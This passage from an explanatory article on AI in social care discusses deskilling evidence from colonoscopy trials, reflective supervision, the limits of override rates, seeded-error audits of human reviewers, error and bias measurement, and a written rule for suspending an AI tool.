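A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

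| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. But workers in a service that uses AI every day are in the same position as the Polish doctors, and they have to cope whenever the tool is down or wrong.

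The Norwegian result is less reassuring about beginners than it looks, because the trial can't rule out that AI slowed their learning. It had no comparison group of beginners who trained without AI. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of 17 months after the first, and people learning a job usually improve over that time. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

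### What carries over to social care

Colonoscopy is most like the parts of social care in which someone has to notice something without a prompt. A night worker who relies on sensor alerts may stop listening for a resident who is breathing oddly, and a manager used to AI case histories may stop looking for the gap between two addresses. Writing an assessment is less similar because it takes much longer, involves another person's wishes and has no laboratory result to show who was right. A council therefore cannot use the six-point figure to estimate how much skill its social workers might lose.

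Workers' ability to form a view of someone's situation from what that person says and does is worth protecting, because they need it both on the visit and when they check the AI's draft. Forgetting how to format the council's assessment form would harm few families.

One remedy is for each worker to do an occasional assessment without AI, perhaps one a month. Based on the time saving Swindon reported, each would take about two and a half hours longer than one done with AI. A newly qualified worker could do her first 20 assessments without AI and start using AI drafts once her supervisor is satisfied with her work. If the tool might catch something she has missed, she can check its output after finishing her assessment but before anyone acts on it, so that the person being assessed still benefits from the tool. Care workers who use an app to assess pain can also make their own judgement first,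 by writing down whether they think the person is in pain before they open the app, which takes seconds.

Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided work for doctors, but calls this a research question because nobody knows how often to hold them or how large a decline they could detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a service would need about 800 cases before introducing the tool and 800 afterwards, which is a lot for a small team. Twelve assessments a year are useful practice, and a supervisor can learn a lot from reading them, but twelve are too few to show a decline of that size. Councils that want to measure a decline should pool their results and collect the first set before they switch the tool on.

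The other remedy is reflective supervision, a regular meeting in which a worker examines how she reached a judgement with someone more experienced. The supervisor can choose one AI-assisted case at random, because a worker who picks her own will tend to bring one that went well. Good questions include "What did you think before you read the draft?" and "What did you change?" If the worker answers "nothing" to the second question for six cases in a row, she and the supervisor should listen to part of a recording together. Cooner and Webb recommend talking about AI in supervision, but note that there is very little evidence on whether it leads to better decisions.

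### Two teams with the same override rate

Supervision covers only a few cases. To find out whether reviewers are checking the rest, many managers will use the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that staff reject, because the software can count it automatically. On its own, the rate is nearly useless for this purpose. If two teams each override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, their rates are the same, even if one team checks every recommendation and the other checks only a few.

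| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations from the tool | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 15 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2 | 135 |

A team can have a low override rate because its tool is good and attentive reviewers find little to correct, or because the tool is bad and reviewers accept nine-tenths of its mistakes. Sánchez adds that cases may be simple or the workflow may give staff no opportunity to disagree, and warns that a high rate can come from fatigue with constant alerts. Setting a target would make the rate less informative, since staff can meet any target by overriding at random.

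An experienced colleague can tell the teams apart by taking 50 accepted recommendations from each and deciding those cases afresh, without seeing what the tool proposed. About seven of Team B's 50 would be wrong, and probably none of Team A's. For AI-written notes, the share of drafts that staff edit has the same weakness as the override rate, so it needs the same kind of check.

### Catching 12 errors out of 20

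An auditor can test reviewers directly by seeding errors in a few real draft notes before the workers see them. The drafts need to be real because a worker can't check a made-up case against her memory of the visit. The auditor keeps a list of the changes, excludes urgent cases, and holds every altered note out of the case file until somebody has removed the error. Staff should know that the audit takes place but not which notes it includes.

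If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, their measured detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. If their true rate were 36%, they would catch 12 or more only about one time in 40, and if it were 81%, they would catch 12 or fewer about as rarely. The manager knows that the reviewers miss many errors, but can't tell whether they miss a fifth or nearly two-thirds. If they caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

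If a service that writes 10,000 notes a year spreads 20 seeded errors across all of them, only one note in 500 contains a seeded error, which is too few to alert reviewers. Planting all 20 in one week would give a quicker answer, but it would overstate how well reviewers normally do, because people find more errors when errors are common.

### The errors that remain

The detection rate determines how many errors remain in signed records. Suppose 400 of those 10,000 drafts (4%) contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 70% of them. They correct 280 and miss 120. If the true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, as in the smaller audit, they could miss between 76 and 256.

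For comparison, the service should also audit some notes that staff wrote themselves. In the calculation above, halving the tool's error rate would leave 60 errors after review. With the existing tool, reviewers would have to catch 85% of errors instead of 70% to get the same result. This supports Green's view that an agency should fix a poor tool before it relies on staff to correct it.

The service also has to estimate the 4%, and no single reviewer will find every error, so two people can check the same 500 drafts separately. Suppose the first finds 16 serious errors, the second finds 15, and 12 are the same. The second reviewer found three-quarters of the first's errors (12 of 16), so the second's 15 are probably about three-quarters of the total. That puts the total at about 20 errors, or 4%. Together they found 19, so they probably missed one. If both tend to overlook the same fluently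 written fabrications, the true number is higher.

### Outcomes by group, and complaints

The audit should break these errors down by group, as the original test did. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 notes come from conversations held through an interpreter, and 13% of these drafts contain a serious error, compared with 3% of the others. The overall rate is still 4%. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors in each group, 39 remain in the notes from interpreted conversations and 81 in the rest. People who needed an interpreter are more than four times as likely to have a serious error in their signed record (3.9% against 0.9%).

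The audit should also follow what happens to people afterwards, because a tool can predict accurately and still treat a group unfairly. Sánchez describes an American algorithm that selected patients for extra help by predicting their future medical costs. It predicted costs well, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness instead of cost raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. No doctor could have seen this pattern in a single patient's score. A council can look for similar patterns by comparing hours of care, waiting times and refusals for people in different groups who have similar needs.

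Complaints are a poor measure of how often errors happen, since many people never see their records or are afraid to object, but they are a good reason to look further. When a family disputes a sentence in a record, the service should check whether AI wrote it. If so, the service should search other notes from the same version of the tool for the same fault. It should also pay attention to groups that never complain. For example, if nobody who used an interpreter has complained in a year, the most likely reason is that they don't know how to.

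### A rule for suspending the tool

The service needs a written rule for when to stop using an AI tool, as it does for a bedroom sensor. Some events justify stopping the same day, such as a statement invented by the tool that has influenced a safeguarding decision, the same serious error in two unconnected cases, or a change of model that the supplier did not announce.

A service needs a numerical limit on errors to detect a gradual decline in checking. Suppose a second reviewer checks 200 signed notes against their recordings each quarter, with the service's permission to keep that audio a little longer, and the service suspends the tool if six or more contain a serious error. If 1.2% of signed notes are wrong, as in the example of 120 in 10,000, the service would suspend the tool unnecessarily in about one quarter in 29. If reviewers stopped checking altogether and the rate rose to 4%,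 the service would detect the rise in the first quarter about four times in five. With a lower limit, it would detect a decline sooner but suspend the tool unnecessarily more often.

The suspension should apply only to the task that failed and last until the tool passes the original tests again. A tool that invents statements in needs assessments may still be fit to take minutes at a team meeting. Parker fears that one well-publicised error could make the whole sector abandon AI transcription. A council is less likely to panic if it can point to a suspension rule it has already followed.

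Switching the tool off does not correct any errors in notes staff have already signed. Someone has to recheck those written since the last satisfactory audit, starting with the ones that support a decision still in force, such as a child's protection plan or a cut in a widow's evening visits.
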